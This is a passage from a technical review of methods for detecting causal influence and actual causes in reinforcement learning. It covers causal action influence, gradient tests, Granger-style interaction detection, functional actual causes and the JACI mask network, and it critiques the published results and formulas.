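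Seitzer and colleagues compared the measure with the true influences in two environments. They reported AUC and the best F1 score any threshold could achieve, rather than fixing a threshold in advance. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of detected influences that are real with the share of real influences that are detected.

| Method | Sliding: AUC | Sliding: F1 | Pick and place: AUC | Pick and place: F1 |
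|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Physical contact | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Checking for contact misses some cases of influence, because an arm can affect an object it isn't touching if it can reach the object within the step. The pick-and-place scores are less certain than they look, because the "true" influences came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step.

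For training, Seitzer and colleagues mostly used the raw value of $C_j(s)$, so they needed no threshold. With this value as its only reward, the simulated arm learned to grasp an object and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When they added it to the ordinary task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate in about a quarter of the episodes it otherwise needed. Choosing exploratory actions by their predicted influence, instead of at random, about doubled learning speed.

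These results depend on a forward model that has learned what the actions do. Seitzer and colleagues report that deep networks sometimes fail to learn the relationship between an action and an object. The training data must also include actions similar to the counterfactual ones being tested, which recordings of a skilled agent may lack.

Causal action influence measures only the influence of the agent's own action, so it can't show whether a stove heated a pot or one ball hit another. Seitzer and colleagues left influence between objects to later work.

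### Small changes to one factor

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *ELDEN*, extended the search to influences between objects. They start from the but-for test but vary each factor only near its actual value. For a small enough change, the derivative of the forward model gives the answer. Their rule is that factor $i$ influences factor $j$'s next state if

$$\left|\frac{\partial p(s'_j \mid s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right| \ge \epsilon .$$

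The left-hand side is the rate at which the probability of the observed outcome changes as factor $i$ changes. The threshold $\epsilon$ was 0.0003 in the main experiments.

To see what this leaves out, consider a ball at position 7 on a line, one unit short of a wall at position 8. The ball rolls half a unit to the right in each step unless the wall stops it. With $b$ for the ball's position and $w$ for the wall's, the next position is

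$$b' = \min(b + 0.5,\; w).$$

| Wall at | Ball moves to |
|---|---|
| 8 (observed) | 7.5 |
| 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 7 |

At the observed state, the derivative of $b'$ with respect to $w$ is exactly zero, because moving the wall slightly has no effect on the ball. Under the gradient test, the wall therefore didn't influence the ball. But moving the wall one unit closer would have stopped the ball from moving, so the wall's position passes the but-for test and satisfies contrastive necessity. A perfect forward model and a lower threshold would not change the gradient test's result, because the gradient depends only on states close to the observed one, and the counterfactual states that matter are farther away.

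The gradient's result may be more useful in this case. When the ball reaches 7.8, the wall will stop it at 8, and the derivative with respect to $w$ becomes 1. The test therefore detects the wall just when the wall begins to affect the motion, and would also exclude the obstacle far behind the pusher.

But a test that uses only small changes can also miss causes that everyone would accept. Suppose a pot cooks equally well anywhere on a burner. Moving the pot a millimetre doesn't affect the food, so the derivative is zero, even though the food is cooking only because the pot is on the burner. An agent learning to cook needs to know about that influence.

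A broader test draws many random values for a factor, runs the forward model on each, and checks how much the predictions vary. If the wall were equally likely to be anywhere between 7 and 17, 5% of the draws would change where the ball goes, and whether the wall counted as a cause would depend on the threshold. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe such a test and credit it to Pitis, Creager and Garg, though the learned masks in the 2020 experiments came from attention.

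The formula has another problem when factors are continuous. Hu and colleagues model these factors with a normal distribution of fixed width, centred on the network's prediction. If the prediction is exactly right, the observed outcome sits at the peak of the curve, where a slight shift of the curve doesn't change the height. Taken literally, the formula then gives zero even for a factor that matters. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid this in their version of the test by taking the derivative of the predicted outcome instead of the derivative of the probability.

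### How well the gradient test worked

The gradients of an ordinary forward model did not reliably show which objects affected each other. Hu and colleagues note that training errors sometimes produce large derivatives between unrelated objects. They added a penalty on the size of the derivatives during training, so that the network would respond only to inputs needed for its predictions. Yes-or-no factors, such as whether a tap is on, have no derivative, so they also trained the network on blends of pairs of recorded transitions, which lets it accept values in between. Together, the two changes raised the AUC from 0.48 to 0.71 in one household environment and from 0.44 to 0.78 in another; both starting values were slightly worse than guessing.

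Each method was trained on 500,000 transitions from a scripted policy designed to show every kind of influence, then tested on 50 new episodes. At most 3% of the possible influences were active at any time. One rival method compared the probability of the observed outcome with and without a factor as an input.

| Environment | Gradient: AUC / F1 | With and without the factor: AUC / F1 | Attention: AUC / F1 |
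|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing a fish | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.63 |
| Washing a car | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| Cooking with a robot arm | 0.66 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.22 |

The gradient test had the highest AUC everywhere but never the highest F1. Hu and colleagues write that their method "correctly identifies local dependencies" in all domains, which seems to overstate the results. A detector would get an F1 of 0.25 if three quarters of the influences it reported were false and it missed three quarters of the real ones. The gradient test's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. The with-and-without comparison needs a separate prediction for each factor left out, so with $N$ factors it takes about $N$ times as much.

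Even a weak detector can help exploration. Hu and colleagues trained five forward models and rewarded the agent for reaching states where the models disagreed about which influences were present. Once an agent has learned that it can move a meatball with a pot, this reward encourages it to try the stove instead of studying how the meatball rolls. Their agent was the only one in the main comparison to learn the car-washing task, the cooking task and a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, though one of its three training runs on each task failed to find a good policy. In the simpler thawing task, an agent that sought out hard-to-predict events learned faster than theirs.

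Hu and colleagues report that a bad threshold could make the method fail completely, and they suggest finding a way to set it automatically. The gradients may matter less, because the agent also learned the cooking task when the researchers built the same exploration reward from the with-and-without comparison.

### Predicting with and without another object

Chuck, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains*, based their whole method on a comparison of this kind. They adapted Clive Granger's 1969 statistical test of whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. Applied to a full set of recordings, Granger's test finds only general causes, and can miss even those. For example, in the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a randomly moved paddle touches the ball only about once in 1,000 steps, so its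 effect is easy to miss in an average.

They therefore apply the comparison to each transition separately. A passive model predicts the ball's next state from the ball alone, and an active model predicts it from the ball and the paddle. Let $\ell_{\text{pas}}$ and $\ell_{\text{act}}$ be the logarithms of the probability that each model gave to what actually happened. The paddle interacted with the ball if

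$$\ell_{\text{act}} > \epsilon_{\text{act}} \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{pas}} < \epsilon_{\text{pas}} .$$

In words, the active model must predict well and the passive model must predict badly.

| What happened | Passive model | Active model | Paddle interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball flew through empty space | Accurate | Accurate | No |
| The ball bounced off the paddle | Inaccurate | Accurate | Yes |
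| Something else deflected the ball | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | No |

The condition on the active model handles the case in the last row. Without it, the rule would count the paddle as the cause of every surprising movement, including random ones. Chuck, Black and colleagues set the two thresholds by hand, according to how random the environment is.

Because the rule uses the observed next state, it can distinguish transitions that causal action influence treats alike. When a robot arm near an object moves away, the passive model correctly predicts that the object will stay put, so the rule detects no interaction. It also detects no interaction with the wall one unit from the ball, provided that in most recordings a ball at that position rolled on freely.

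That proviso matters because the rule never specifies a counterfactual state. The passive model has no information about the paddle, so its prediction is in effect an average over the paddle positions that occurred in the recordings when the ball was in that position. If the recordings come from an expert who always meets the ball with the middle of the paddle, the passive model can learn that balls at the bottom of the screen bounce, and predict each bounce accurately. The rule would then find no interactions, although every bounce still depends on the paddle. With recordings of a beginner, the same bounce would count as an interaction.

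The rule also tests only one pair of objects at a time. If two robots have to push together to move a heavy box, an active model that includes only one of them can't predict the movement well, so the rule may identify neither robot as a cause.

Chuck, Black and colleagues used the detected interactions to teach an agent a chain of skills. In Breakout it first learned to move the paddle, then to direct the ball with it. After 300,000 steps its average score was 90.7, while a standard agent scored 85.6 after 5 million. In a simulated task where a robot had to push a block around penalty areas, the standard agent never learned to touch the block and scored −30. Their agent scored −21.6 after 700,000 steps.

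The Breakout result is weaker evidence for this test than for using interactions in general. An older method that used handwritten physical rules, such as whether two objects were close, to find interactions learned the game about as fast, and one version learned it faster. But the new method did better when the game changed, with the highest average score on each of six modified versions of Breakout.

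Pitis, Seitzer, Hu and their colleagues had published scores for how accurately such methods detected interactions, but their papers used different environments and different definitions of a true influence. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues overlooked these scores when they wrote in 2024 that researchers had tried the methods on tasks without directly measuring that accuracy. When Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods themselves, gradients, attention and random resampling all made more errors than a network trained to produce its own mask. By 2025, Chuck, Feng and colleagues were selecting hindsight goals with a forward model that could predict what would happen if an object were absent.

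## Restricting which counterfactual states count: functional actual causes (2024)

In the pusher example, an obstacle 300 places behind the pusher counts as a cause of a successful push, because one of its 1,000 other positions would have blocked the push. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues defined functional actual causes to exclude such cases without ranking states by normality. Their definition leaves contrastive necessity unchanged, so the distant obstacle still passes that part of the test, and the sufficiency and minimality conditions have to exclude it.

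### Invariant preimages

Let $X$ be some of the state factors and $C$ all the others. Let $f_Y$ be the function that gives the outcome $Y$ from the state and the background values $u$. An invariant preimage of $Y$ with respect to $X$, written $IVP(X;Y)$, is a set of states in which

$$f_Y(s_X, s_C, u) = f_Y(s_X, s'_C, u) \quad \text{for all } s, s' \text{ in the set with } s_X = s'_X .$$

Under this equation, any two states in the set that agree on $X$ lead to the same outcome, regardless of their other factors. The equation does not constrain states outside the set.

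The discrete pusher world has 1,001 positions for the pusher and 1,001 for the obstacle, or 1,002,001 states. The obstacle interferes with a push in only three of them. The rest form an invariant preimage with respect to the pusher alone, because in those states the pusher's position determines where the block ends up. The three exceptions can form a second invariant preimage, with respect to both the pusher and the obstacle. The equation holds trivially there, since two states that agree on both factors are the same state.

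Researchers studying graphical models have long used a similar idea, context-specific independence, in which some variables stop mattering once others take particular values. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues relax it by requiring independence only within a chosen set of states, and they add the necessity condition.

The new sufficiency condition, functional sufficiency, requires that $X = x$ be weakly sufficient for the outcome and that the observed state lie in $IVP(X;Y)$. The first requirement adds nothing for an event that really happened, so only the second restricts what counts as sufficient. With the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200, the pusher's position is functionally sufficient for the block to end at 501. It isn't directly sufficient, because an obstacle at 501 would have stopped the push.

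Functional and direct sufficiency are equivalent if the invariant preimage contains every state that has the same value of $X$ as the observed one (Theorem 4.8). Functional sufficiency reduces to weak sufficiency if a single set contains all the states and its list of causes includes every factor. It can therefore be as strict as direct sufficiency or as lax as weak sufficiency, depending on how we divide up the states.

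### The full definition

The definition judges a whole division of the states at once. Each state belongs to exactly one set, and each set has a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks the factors in $X$. Given such a division, $X = x$ is a functional actual cause of $Y = y$ in the observed state $s^*$ if it meets four conditions:

- **Factuality.** $X = x$ and $Y = y$ both happened.
- **Necessity.** $X = x$ passes ordinary contrastive necessity with some witness set.
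- **Sufficiency.** $s^*$ lies in $IVP(X;Y)$.
- **Minimality.** The division has the lowest possible cost,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k |\mathcal{I}_k|\,|b_k| ,$$

where $|\mathcal{I}_k|$ is the number of states in set $k$ and $|b_k|$ is the number of ones in its mask. The cost is therefore the number of causes named, added up over all states. Naming both factors in every state of the pusher world would cost 2,004,002. The division into the pusher's set and the three exceptions would cost 1,002,004.

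Earlier definitions check minimality in the observed state by testing whether a smaller part of the cause would suffice. Here, the global cost ensures minimality. By Theorem 4.6, if a division minimizes that cost, no smaller part of a functional actual cause also meets the other conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out another division with the same cost but different causes.

The cost is also meant to serve the purpose of a normality ranking. Suppose the mover, which advances one place unless the obstacle is exactly there, starts at 0 with the obstacle at 0, 1 or 2. It gets stuck only when the obstacle is at 1. The equation doesn't allow all three states to share the mask "mover alone", because the mover's position is the same in each but the outcome differs. Naming both factors in the stuck state and the mover alone in the other two gives a total cost of 4, while the reverse gives 5. The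 lower-cost choice names the obstacle only in the rarer case, when it is in the way.

That result depends on counting every state equally, as Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues do. They suggest weighting states by how likely they are, but leave this to later work. Suppose the obstacle sits at 1 in 80% of trials. Naming both factors when the mover is stuck, and one otherwise, then gives an average of 1.8 factors per trial. Naming both when it advances gives 1.2. Choosing the lower average would make the mover alone the cause of getting stuck, and make the obstacle part of the cause when the mover advances. People often talk about causes this way, citing the unusual event. But an agent that has to learn to get round the obstacle needs it to be counted as a cause when it is in the way, however common that is.

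Leaving contrastive necessity unchanged also has the odd effect of assigning joint causes when nothing is pushing the block. Suppose the pusher is at 3, the block is at 500, and the obstacle is just in front of the block at 501. Moving the pusher alone can't change the outcome because the obstacle would stop any push, and moving the obstacle alone can't change it because the pusher is too far away. Moving both can, so the definition counts them as joint causes of the block staying at 500. The same happens in all 999 states with the obstacle at 501 and the pusher out of reach.

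### Where the cheapest answer is still wrong

Taken literally, these conditions don't reliably exclude the distant obstacle. With the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200 again, the obstacle alone passes contrastive necessity. We can then assign the mask "obstacle alone" to every state with the pusher at 499. No two of these states have the obstacle in the same place, so the invariance equation can't fail among them. Each state adds 1 to the total being minimized, the same as if we had named the pusher. The two choices therefore tie, and in some of the divisions with the smallest total, the obstacle is the sole cause of the successful push.

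The modified Halpern-Pearl definition does worse on another of the paper's examples. A rocket has two thrusters and launches if at least one of them fires. A bird can be at any of 1,001 positions, and only at position 500 does it knock out the wiring and prevent the launch. Suppose both thrusters fire and the bird is at position 200. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bird's position is a cause of the launch. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that under their own definition, the cause would be the pair of thrusters instead.

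The four conditions don't support that. Neither thruster passes contrastive necessity alone, because the other would still launch the rocket, so a mask that names the thrusters must include both, for a penalty of 2. The bird passes alone, for a penalty of 1. Giving the mask "bird alone" to every launch with both thrusters firing breaks no other condition, so the division with the lowest penalty makes the bird the sole cause in all 1,000 of those states. The Queen of England problem is more extreme here than under the modified definition, which at least counts the thrusters as a joint cause too.

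The penalty depends only on how many factors a mask names, not on how much each one matters. It is therefore lower for one factor that could have changed the outcome in a single, very unusual position than for two factors that caused the outcome.

### Requiring more than one alternative

An appendix to the paper offers two stricter conditions that deal with this. α-necessity requires that at least a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the candidate's possible values would change the outcome:

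$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}(X)|} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{R}(X)} \mathbb{1}\big[(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w^*]\; Y \neq y\big] \;\ge\; \alpha_1 .$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(X)$ is the set of values that $X$ can take, $w^*$ denotes the actual values at which the witness set is held, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When $\alpha_1 = 1/|\mathcal{R}(X)|$, one favourable alternative is enough to satisfy the condition, which is then ordinary contrastive necessity.

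In the discrete pusher world, each factor has 1,001 possible positions, including its actual one. For each factor, the table gives the number of positions that would change where the block ends up if the other factor stayed where it is.

| Pusher at | Obstacle at | Block ends at | Pusher positions that change this | Obstacle positions that change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 200 | 501 | 1,000 | 1 |
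| 499 | 501 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 502 | 501 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 500 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, where the push succeeds, 99.9% of pusher positions would change the outcome, compared with 0.1% of obstacle positions, so any threshold between those figures keeps the pusher and excludes the obstacle. In the second row, where the obstacle blocks the push, the obstacle passes almost any threshold. The pusher fails even contrastive necessity, because the block would have stayed at 500 wherever the pusher started. In the third row, the obstacle lets the block move one place instead of two, and both factors pass easily. The condition doesn't use distance, so it also works for the chatbot, where only one of the engineer's 1,000 actions would have changed the output.

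In the last row, the pusher is far away and the block doesn't move. Only two pusher positions, about 0.2%, would change that. With a threshold of 1%, the pusher, the obstacle and the two together all fail the necessity test, since only 2,000 of the 1,002,001 joint positions would move the block. It may well be right to say that nothing caused the block to stay put, but the definition doesn't allow that answer. It requires each state's mask to pass the test, and an empty mask can't pass because it leaves nothing to change, so no valid division of the states exists at that threshold.

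The fractions also depend on the range of values that the modeller allows. If the pusher and obstacle could only occupy positions 495 to 505, one obstacle position in 11, or 9%, would block the push. With a threshold of 5%, an obstacle behind the pusher would then be a cause in this short corridor but not in the long one, even though the push is the same. The formula also weights all positions equally. If someone put the obstacle in front of the block in half of all trials in the long corridor, half of the pushes would be blocked, but the formula would still give that position a weight of 0.1%.

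The second condition, α-sufficiency, varies the other factors instead. With $X$ at its actual value, at most a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the values of the remaining factors $C$ may change the outcome:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}(C)|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{R}(C)} \mathbb{1}\big[(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x, C \leftarrow c, W \leftarrow w^*]\; Y \neq y\big] \;\le\; \alpha_0 .$$

With $\alpha_0 = 0$, the condition is direct sufficiency. With $\alpha_0$ close to 1, it requires only weak sufficiency. If we put every other factor in the witness set, nothing is left to vary and the condition always holds, so the calculations below use an empty witness set.

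α-sufficiency breaks the tie in the successful push. If we fix the obstacle at 200 and vary the pusher, 1,000 of 1,001 pusher positions give a different outcome, so the obstacle alone fails for any reasonable $\alpha_0$. The pusher at 499 gives a different outcome for only one obstacle position. It therefore passes unless $\alpha_0$ is below 1/1,001, which would bring back direct sufficiency's objection that the obstacle could have been in the way.

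The rocket example needs both conditions. With the bird at 200, one of the four thruster settings prevents the launch, so an $\alpha_0$ below 1/4 excludes the bird alone. Three pairs then tie at a cost of 2: the two thrusters, and either thruster with the bird. The pairs that include the bird pass contrastive necessity only because the bird could have been at 500, so they pass α-necessity only for thresholds up to 1/1,001. The two thrusters pass for thresholds up to 1/4. An $\alpha_1$ of 5%, for example, would leave only the two thrusters, as Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues intended.

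### Exhaustive search in a 12-state world

If the equations are known and the states are few, a computer can find the cheapest division by trying everything. The paper calls this procedure Algorithm 0. It works in four steps:

1. For each state, list the masks that satisfy necessity with some witness set.
2. For each possible set of states, keep the masks that all its states share, and discard those that violate invariance.
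3. Go through every way of dividing up all the states and giving each set a different mask from its list.
4. Return every division that has the lowest cost.

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the search on a mover world with four positions for the mover (0 to 3) and three for the obstacle (0 to 2). Two factors allow four masks, and each of the 12 states gets one mask, so there are $4^{12}$ (about 16.8 million) possible assignments. They also ran the search with α-sufficiency or invariance switched off.

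| Mover at | Obstacle at | Mover ends at | Full search | Without α-sufficiency | Without invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Mover | Obstacle | Mover |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Both | Mover | Mover |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Mover | Obstacle | Both |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Mover | Mover | Mover |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Mover | Obstacle | Mover |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Both | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| 2 or 3 | Anywhere | One place further | Mover | Mover | Mover |
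| **Total cost** | | | **14** | **12** | **13** |

The full search gives the intended answer. The obstacle is part of the cause only in the two states where it blocks the mover, for a total cost of $10 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 14$. Other valid assignments cost up to 24, the total when both factors are named in every state.

Without α-sufficiency, the search selects a worse answer with a cost of 12, the lowest possible because every state needs at least one cause. In this answer, an obstacle at 0 is the sole cause of the mover advancing from 0 to 1, and the mover is the sole cause of its own failure to advance when the obstacle is directly ahead. Both claims satisfy contrastive necessity, and the search chooses them so that no two states with the same mask contradict each other.

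Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard this mainly as a problem of small worlds, where a few states with equal outcomes can be grouped under a mask that is too short. The tie in the pusher world suggests that the problem is more general, since that world has over a million states. They considered α-sufficiency enough to fix the mover world, and they got accurate results there without α-necessity. The rocket suggests that α-sufficiency wouldn't be enough everywhere.

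They also conclude that the invariant preimage is essential, because in the version without invariance the mover alone counts as the cause both when it advances from 0 and when it is stuck at 0. That can't be right if only the mover's position matters. However, the α-sufficiency formula would already prevent this for any $\alpha_0$ below 1/2. If the same value of $X$ passed for two different outcomes, each outcome would have to occur for more than half of the values of the other factors, which is impossible. α-sufficiency therefore guarantees invariance at such thresholds, and we can find the smallest passing mask for each state separately, without dividing up the whole state space.

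By the formula, the search gives the intended answer only if $\alpha_0$ is at least 1/3 and below 1/2. Below 1/3, the obstacle becomes part of the cause in all six states where the mover starts at 0 or 1. At 1/2, the search selects the obstacle alone as the cause when it blocks the mover at 1. Invariance is therefore redundant throughout the working range.

The program may have applied a different condition. The paper's description in words counts the values of the *candidate* for which the other factors could matter, whereas its formula counts the values of the *other factors* that would change the outcome. On the first reading, the mover alone passes in every state if $\alpha_0$ is at least 1/2, the obstacle alone never passes if $\alpha_0$ is below 1, and invariance forces the search to name both when the mover is stuck. This reading also leads to the answer with a cost of 14. Neither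 reading explains the result published for the search without invariance, which has a cost of 13, because naming the mover in all 12 states would then cost only 12. So the experiment shows that some additional condition is needed to get the intended answer, but is weak evidence about which one.

### Eight textbook cases

Philosophers usually test a definition of actual cause on small stories with widely accepted answers. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the exhaustive search on eight of these stories and report that it agrees with most of the accepted answers.

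| Case | What happened | Causes found |
|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | April rain prevented a fire in May, and a June storm then started one | The rain and the June storm together |
| Gang execution | The leader shot, and so did an obedient follower | The leader |
| Halt and charge | A major and a sergeant both gave a corporal orders | The major |
| Halt and charge | The major gave no order, and the sergeant did | The major and the sergeant together |
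| Railway switch | The train arrived | Its track, or the lack of a breakdown (tie) |
| A and B | Both were 1, so the outcome was 1 | A, or B (tie) |
| A or B | Both were 1, so the outcome was 1 | A and B together |
| Exactly one of A and B | Any combination | A, or B (tie) |
| Rock throwing | Suzy and Billy both threw | Suzy's throw, or her rock's hit (tie) |

In the rock-throwing example, the search never counts Billy as a cause when Suzy throws. It reaches this result in the same way as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Suzy's rock hits whenever she throws, so her throw and her hit are interchangeable as causes and have the same cost. If nobody throws, any of the four variables can explain why the bottle didn't break. The paper lists 28 answers with equal cost for this example.

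Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues think such ties are inherent in the problem, and point out that earlier definitions can also find several causes of one event. But when A and B are both required, the modified definition counts each as a cause, while the exhaustive search returns two alternative complete answers, one naming only A and the other only B. Suppose two robots have to push together to move a heavy box. An agent that took either answer would learn that only one of the robots mattered. An $\alpha_0$ below 1/2 would avoid this, because A alone fixes the outcome for only one of B's two values, so the search would return the pair.

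Two of the agreements are weaker than they look. The paper presents its verdict on the gang execution as matching Rosenberg and Glymour's. But according to Beckers, they objected to a definition that excused the follower, and the search also excuses the follower.

In the railway case, the search never returns the switch as a cause, but it represents the track with a single variable. With that choice, the modified definition doesn't count the switch as a cause either. The harder version is Lee and Bareinboim's example of a light with two circuits. There the switch passes contrastive necessity, and naming it is no more complex than naming the live circuit, so the four basic conditions leave it among the tied answers. An $\alpha_0$ below 1/4 would remove it, because one of the four circuit settings turns the light off when the switch is held fixed.

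The published verdicts also seem to need different values of $\alpha_0$. By the formula, the search returns both the rain and the June storm only if $\alpha_0$ is below 1/4. It returns the silent major only if $\alpha_0$ is below 1/3, since otherwise the sergeant alone scores better. The mover world needs a value of at least 1/3, and the ties between A and B need at least 1/2. Because $\alpha_0$ is an input to the search, it could be set differently for each case, but agreement with the textbook answers would then be less impressive, since $\alpha_0$ could be adjusted until they matched.

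These cases may matter little for reinforcement learning. Many are hard because one chain of events cuts off another, and Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that such preemption is less relevant when each model covers a single time step. They leave longer causal chains to future work.

### Why the search cannot scale

The number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of states. A mover world with ten positions for each object has 100 states and $4^{100}$ assignments, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. For the discrete pusher, the number of assignments has more than 600,000 digits. Each extra factor multiplies the number of states and doubles the number of masks. The search also needs the true equations, because it must compute the outcome of every state.

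The algorithms in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* avoid listing everything by expressing the search as logical and arithmetical constraints and using an SMT solver, a standard type of program, to look for a solution. They speed this up by starting with a simplified version of the system and adding detail only where necessary. However, they use a different, probabilistic definition due to Fenton-Glynn, and the paper leaves Markov decision processes to future work. A solver also still needs a model of the system in a form it can process.

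With continuous positions, an exhaustive search isn't defined, because there are infinitely many states to assign. Restricting the search to recorded states doesn't help, because the invariance equation compares states that agree exactly on $X$, and almost no two recorded states do. Nearly every mask would satisfy the equation, including one that included only a distant obstacle, because the data would contain no pair that could violate it. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore replace the exact comparison with a test of prediction. Their method, JACI, trains a forward model to predict the outcome from only the factors that a learned mask lets through.

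## Enforcing necessity through network structure (2024)

For each state, JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference) looks for the smallest set of factors that is enough to predict the outcome. It never checks whether a different value of a factor would have changed the outcome. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead rely on the design of one of its networks to make the factors in the set necessary as well.

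### Two networks and one objective

The mask network, $h$, takes the whole observed state and produces one mask bit for each factor. The masked forward model, $f$, then predicts the outcome using only the factors whose bit is 1. Both networks learn from recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big( |b_i| + \beta\,\big\| f(s_i, b_i) - y_i \big\| \Big), \qquad b_i = h(s_i).$$

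Here $|b_i|$ is the number of ones in the mask, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction errors count relative to the length of the mask.

The two terms stand in for two of the conditions on functional actual causes, minimality and invariance, but neither represents necessity. The sum of the mask lengths is the total cost that the minimality condition minimizes, except that it is taken over recorded states instead of all possible ones. Accurate prediction stands in for invariance because, if $f$ makes no errors, two states with the same mask and the same values for the factors it includes must have the same outcome.

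With a fixed $\beta$, including a factor lowers the objective only if it reduces the prediction error by more than $1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5, for example, JACI should ignore a factor that reduces the error by less than 0.2. So JACI also has a threshold, but on prediction error rather than on a gradient or an attention weight. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the best solution may accept some error in return for shorter masks.

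Each training step updates $f$ and $h$ once each. The mask network's learning rate starts at a tenth of the forward model's. If the mask network learns too quickly, it can settle on masks that are all zeros or all ones before $f$ has learned to use anything in between, and training may never recover.

A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative, so during training $h$ gives each factor a probability $p_k$ instead. The program draws a random bit $z_k$ that is 1 with probability $p_k$ (a Bernoulli sample) and multiplies what $f$ receives about the factor by $p_k z_k$. If $p_k$ is 0.8, what $f$ receives is multiplied by 0.8 four times out of five and by 0 otherwise. As the probabilities approach 0 or 1, this becomes an ordinary mask. After training, a factor counts as a cause only if its probability exceeds 0.99.

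This sampling may help explain why training can get stuck at all zeros. When $z_k$ is 0, the product is 0 whatever $p_k$ is, so the prediction error provides no gradient for raising $p_k$. For a factor with a probability of 1%, this happens in 99 of 100 draws on average, while the penalty on mask length lowers the probability on every draw.

### The adaptive weight

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it was often impossible to find a fixed $\beta$ that worked. They reasoned that when prediction errors are large, the forward model probably lacks information, so hiding more factors would be counterproductive. The pressure for short masks should therefore be weak while errors are large. They used the weight

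$$\beta = \hat\beta\, e^{-\| f(s_i,b_i)-y_i \|},$$

with $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 10, depending on the domain.

The weight $\beta$ shrinks as the prediction error grows, and the printed objective multiplies the error by $\beta$. Large errors therefore count for less relative to the mask length, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The weight would work as intended if it multiplied the mask length instead. The table uses $\hat\beta = 5$.

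| Prediction error | $\beta$ | Weighted error, as printed | Penalty per mask bit, as printed | Penalty per mask bit if $\beta$ multiplied mask length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.52 | 0.45 | 1 | 4.52 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

As printed, the formula gives an error of 3 a smaller penalty than an error of 1. If the program also differentiated through $\beta$, training would increase any error already above 1.

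The equation probably contains a misprint. The paper's list of settings calls this parameter the "adaptive lasso rate". A lasso is a penalty that favours models with few active inputs, so the name fits a weight on the mask length. The code most likely applies the weight there, but anyone who rebuilt JACI from the printed objective would get the wrong behaviour.

### How the network is meant to favour necessity

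The necessity condition enters through the structure of $h$. One small network $\phi$ turns each factor's value $s_k$ into an embedding, a list of numbers. The program adds the embeddings to get a summary of the whole state, and a second small network $g$ combines that summary with each factor's own entry:

$$e_k = \phi(s_k), \qquad G = \sum_j e_j, \qquad b_k = g(e_k, G).$$

The robot, the block and every obstacle go through the same $\phi$ and $g$. Within one state, they also share the summary $G$, so any difference between two factors' mask bits must come from their own values.

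Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that this makes the mask bit depend on the factor's value, and that the structure "biases towards necessity" because necessity also concerns dependence on that value. They don't claim that it guarantees necessity. They chose not to generate counterfactual states and test necessity directly because doing so without a perfect model would make training unstable. This worry is reasonable because, early in training, the forward model's predictions for changed states would be mostly wrong, and the mask network would learn from those predictions while the forward model was learning from the masks.

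With one shared network, whatever it learns about one obstacle applies to the others, and the order in which the objects are listed makes no difference. But sharing also makes it harder to tell the objects apart, and the paper's description doesn't explain how this is resolved. In the pushing task, each object is described by three numbers: two for its position and one that is always 0 except for the target. If the pusher and an obstacle swapped places, the networks would receive the same unordered set of numbers, even though the block might move differently. Presumably the program also labels which object is which.

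The argument for necessity is weak because the outcome can depend on a factor's value when the mask bit doesn't, and vice versa. For example, a mover with no obstacles always advances one place. Its next position depends on its current position in every state, so the correct mask bit is always 1 and doesn't depend on the position. Conversely, the mask bit for a lamp that never affects anything could be 1 when the lamp is bright and 0 otherwise. The bit would then depend on the lamp's value, but the outcome wouldn't. The penalty on mask length would discourage this, but the shared structure would not.

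The structure also does not force the bit to depend on the value. The second network can ignore its inputs and always produce the same bit, which is what happens when JACI gets stuck at all zeros or all ones.

### Prediction without necessity

JACI's masks show which information is enough to predict the outcome, but a factor can supply that information without affecting the outcome. The paper doesn't work through such a case, but suppose a simulator moves a block by the commanded action $a$ whenever the gripper touches it, so the block's next position is $x' = x + a$. The simulator also sets a gripper velocity $v$ equal to $a$, which it only displays on the screen.

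| Action | Velocity | In the recordings? | Block's true movement | Predicted from action | Predicted from velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
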